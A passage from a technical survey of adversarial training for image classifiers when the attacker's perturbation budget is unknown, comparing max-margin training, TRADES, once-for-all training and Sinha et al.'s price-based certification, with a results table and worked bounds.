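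They then trained 32 networks for ℓ∞ attacks and attacked each at eight budgets, from 4/255 to 32/255. An image counted as correct only if the network withstood ten PGD runs against itself and 310 attacks made for the other networks. The table gives accuracy for some of the networks.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average of all eight budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
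| Adversarial, 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% | 20.03% |
| Adversarial, 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% | 23.21% |
| Adversarial, 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% | 9.83% |
| Adversarial, rising to 24/255 | 58.36% | 49.05% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% | 22.55% |
| Max-margin, cap 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% | 19.15% |
| Max-margin, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% | 22.51% |
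| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% | 23.65% |

The defender still has to choose a perturbation size, the cap d_max, and Ding and colleagues say its correct value is difficult to know. But setting the cap too high does much less harm than overestimating the budget in adversarial training. Adversarial training with a fixed budget of 24/255 failed, with accuracy close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Raising the budget gradually from zero prevented this failure, but clean accuracy was still only 58%. Max-margin training with a cap of 32/255 kept 84% clean accuracy. When the decision boundary cannot be moved that far from an image, the method keeps training on the image at whatever distance it has reached.

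Ding and colleagues conclude that max-margin training is the better choice when the attacker's budget is unknown. The table supports this when max-margin training is compared with ordinary adversarial training, but not when it is compared with TRADES. TRADES also trains with a fixed budget, but its loss penalises the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. At budgets up to 12/255, TRADES was 1.6 to 6.1 points more accurate than max-margin training with a cap of 32/255, and at 16/255 it was only 0.7 points less accurate. Clean accuracy was nearly the same. Here the choice of loss mattered more than whether each image had its own budget. The two ideas are compatible, and Ding and colleagues suggest combining them.

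### Changing the trade-off after training

A defender could also postpone the decision until the network is in use. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, trained a single network whose balance between clean and robust accuracy the user can change at any time. Defenders normally train on a mix of clean and attacked images and fix the share of clean images, α, before training. Wang and colleagues instead draw a new α for each training image from six values between 0 and 1, and give it to the network as a second input. Small extra networks turn α into a scale and a shift for each channel of each layer.

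This did not work at first because batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its average and variance, needs different statistics for clean and attacked images. With a single set of statistics, a network for the SVHN house numbers had almost the same robust accuracy, about 62%, for every α from 0 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the purely clean setting its own normalisation layers. The user could then move the network from 94.4% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy to 97.1% clean and 37.3% robust accuracy. This was about as good as training a separate network for each setting, and it also worked for values of α not used in training.

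Training on this mix is close to using a gradient penalty with weight (1 − α)ε, so raising α from 0 to 0.9 is like lowering the penalty weight from 8/255 to 0.8/255 without retraining. This is why such a network might help a defender who is unsure of the budget, although the comparison is loose because curvature matters at 8/255.

Wang and colleagues trained and tested only at a budget of 8/255, so their results do not show how the settings compare against weaker or stronger attackers. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) attributes the fixed trade-off of ordinary adversarial training to both the loss weight and the attack strength. The same design could perhaps take ε as its extra input, which would address an unknown budget more directly.

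The user also needs a reason to change the setting. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that becomes more cautious in an adverse environment. A user can easily notice bad weather but gets no warning of an attacker's invisible changes.

### A price in place of a radius

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the attacker move an input any distance, but charge for it. With a price γ per unit of squared ℓ2 distance, the training loss for an image is

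$$\phi_\gamma(x)=\max_{\delta}\Big[L(x+\delta)-\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2\Big]$$

This is the attacker described earlier for whom a squared gradient penalty is correct, with γ = 1/(2τ). If the loss rises linearly, then at γ = 10 an image with slope 2 moves by 0.1 and one with slope 4 moves by 0.2. The squared distances average 0.025, and the loss rises by an average of 0.5 before the distance penalty is subtracted.

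The size of the attack is therefore something to measure after training. It also leads to a guarantee for other sizes. Let ρ be the average squared perturbation that an attacker may use over the whole dataset. Adding and subtracting the charge shows that the average loss under any such attack is at most

$$\gamma\rho+\text{average of }\phi_\gamma(x)$$

In the example, at ρ = 0.025, this bound allows the loss to rise by 0.5, which is exactly what the attacker achieves. At ρ = 0.1 it allows 1.25, while the true worst rise is 1.0. The bound holds for every ρ and is tightest at the attack size measured after training. It also covers an attacker with a separate budget for each image, if the square of that budget is at most ρ. For new images, Sinha and colleagues add an error term that shrinks as the training set grows, but they warn that this term may be too large for security-critical use.

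The guarantee holds only if training finds the true maximum of the expression in brackets. Gradient ascent does this reliably only when γ is large compared with the curvature of the loss, because the expression then has a single peak. When γ is too small, the method becomes a heuristic like adversarial training. But a large γ keeps the perturbations small, so the method guarantees only small to moderate robustness. The guarantee also requires smooth activation functions, because finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

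Sinha and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a penalty of about 0.37. At this value, the expression had a single peak for 98% of the training images. They measured the resulting perturbation size and used it as the budget for PGD training, for a fair comparison. Both networks had at least 99% clean accuracy, and the one trained with the penalty was more robust to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, except at large attack budgets, where the method did worse than its competitors. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

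The defender still has to choose γ, and no attacker publishes a price. But the curvature condition at least gives a lower limit for γ that depends only on the network and the data. For the same attacker, Finlay and Oberman also take the curvature of the loss into account. If C is the largest curvature, a penalty of (λ/2)‖∇ₓL‖∗² bounds the attacker's net gain when

$$\lambda=\frac{\tau}{1-\tau C}$$

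With τC = 0.5, the weight is twice what the straight-line estimate suggests, and if τC reaches 1 the bound no longer exists. They remark that the defender need not know τ or C, because λ absorbs both. The defender still has to find a good λ.

### Noise that the defender does not have to know

For linear regression with ℓ∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues report that the best training radius for their error bounds does not depend on the variance of the noise. This does not solve the problem of the unknown budget, because the noise here is random error in the targets yᵢ, not an attacker's perturbations of the inputs, and the bounds concern prediction error without an attack.

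Changing the units of the target shows why. The lasso, a standard method, minimises the average of r² + λ‖w‖₁, where r is the residual and w the weights. If every target becomes ten times as large, the corresponding weights and residuals do too. The first term then grows a hundredfold and the second only tenfold, so λ has to grow tenfold to keep the balance. Adversarial training minimises the average of (|r| + ε‖w‖₁)², which grows a hundredfold, so the best ε stays the same. A gradient penalty on the squared error behaves in the same way, because the gradient contains the residual. With either method, the defender doesn't need to know the scale of the targets but still needs to know the size of the attack.

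Ribeiro and colleagues also study the linear model that fits the training data perfectly with the smallest dual norm ‖w‖∗, which is optimal for all small enough training budgets. They show that an attack on new data with any budget ε raises the root of the expected squared error by at most ε‖w‖∗. The defender can therefore train without choosing a budget and then calculate the maximum increase for each attack budget. This result depends on the model being linear and assumes that training and testing use the same norm.

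### Accuracy over a range of budgets

Researchers can report robust accuracy at many budgets, whatever the training method. Ding and colleagues report it at eight budgets, and Sinha and colleagues plot the error rate against attack size in two norms. A reader concerned with a particular attacker can then look up the result at that attacker's budget, even if the researchers did not plan for it.

Such a curve can also show differences that are not visible at a single budget. Ding and colleagues adversarially trained one network for a budget of 8/255 and another for 16/255. At 8/255 the two have nearly the same robust accuracy, 46.5% and 46.1%, but the first leads by 10 points at 4/255 and trails by 10 points at 16/255.

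Averaging the curve again requires a choice of budgets, and that choice can change which network scores higher. The network trained for 16/255 leads 23.2% to 20.0% when averaged over all eight budgets, but trails 52.0% to 57.1% over the two smallest. An equally weighted average over budgets up to 32/255 gives half its weight to attacks of 20/255 or more, which few defenders expect to withstand.

The average distance to the boundary, which Finlay and Oberman report, has the same property. If misclassified images count as distance zero, it equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. Estimating this area from the clean accuracy and the robust accuracy at the eight budgets gives about 8.1/255 for adversarial training at 8/255, 8.9/255 for max-margin training with a cap of 32/255, and 9.3/255 for TRADES. These are probably overestimates, since a stronger attack could only lower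 the curves.

Accuracy at large budgets is useful for checking the attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can make every image grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy stays well above chance there, the attack has failed, and the results at smaller budgets are suspect too.
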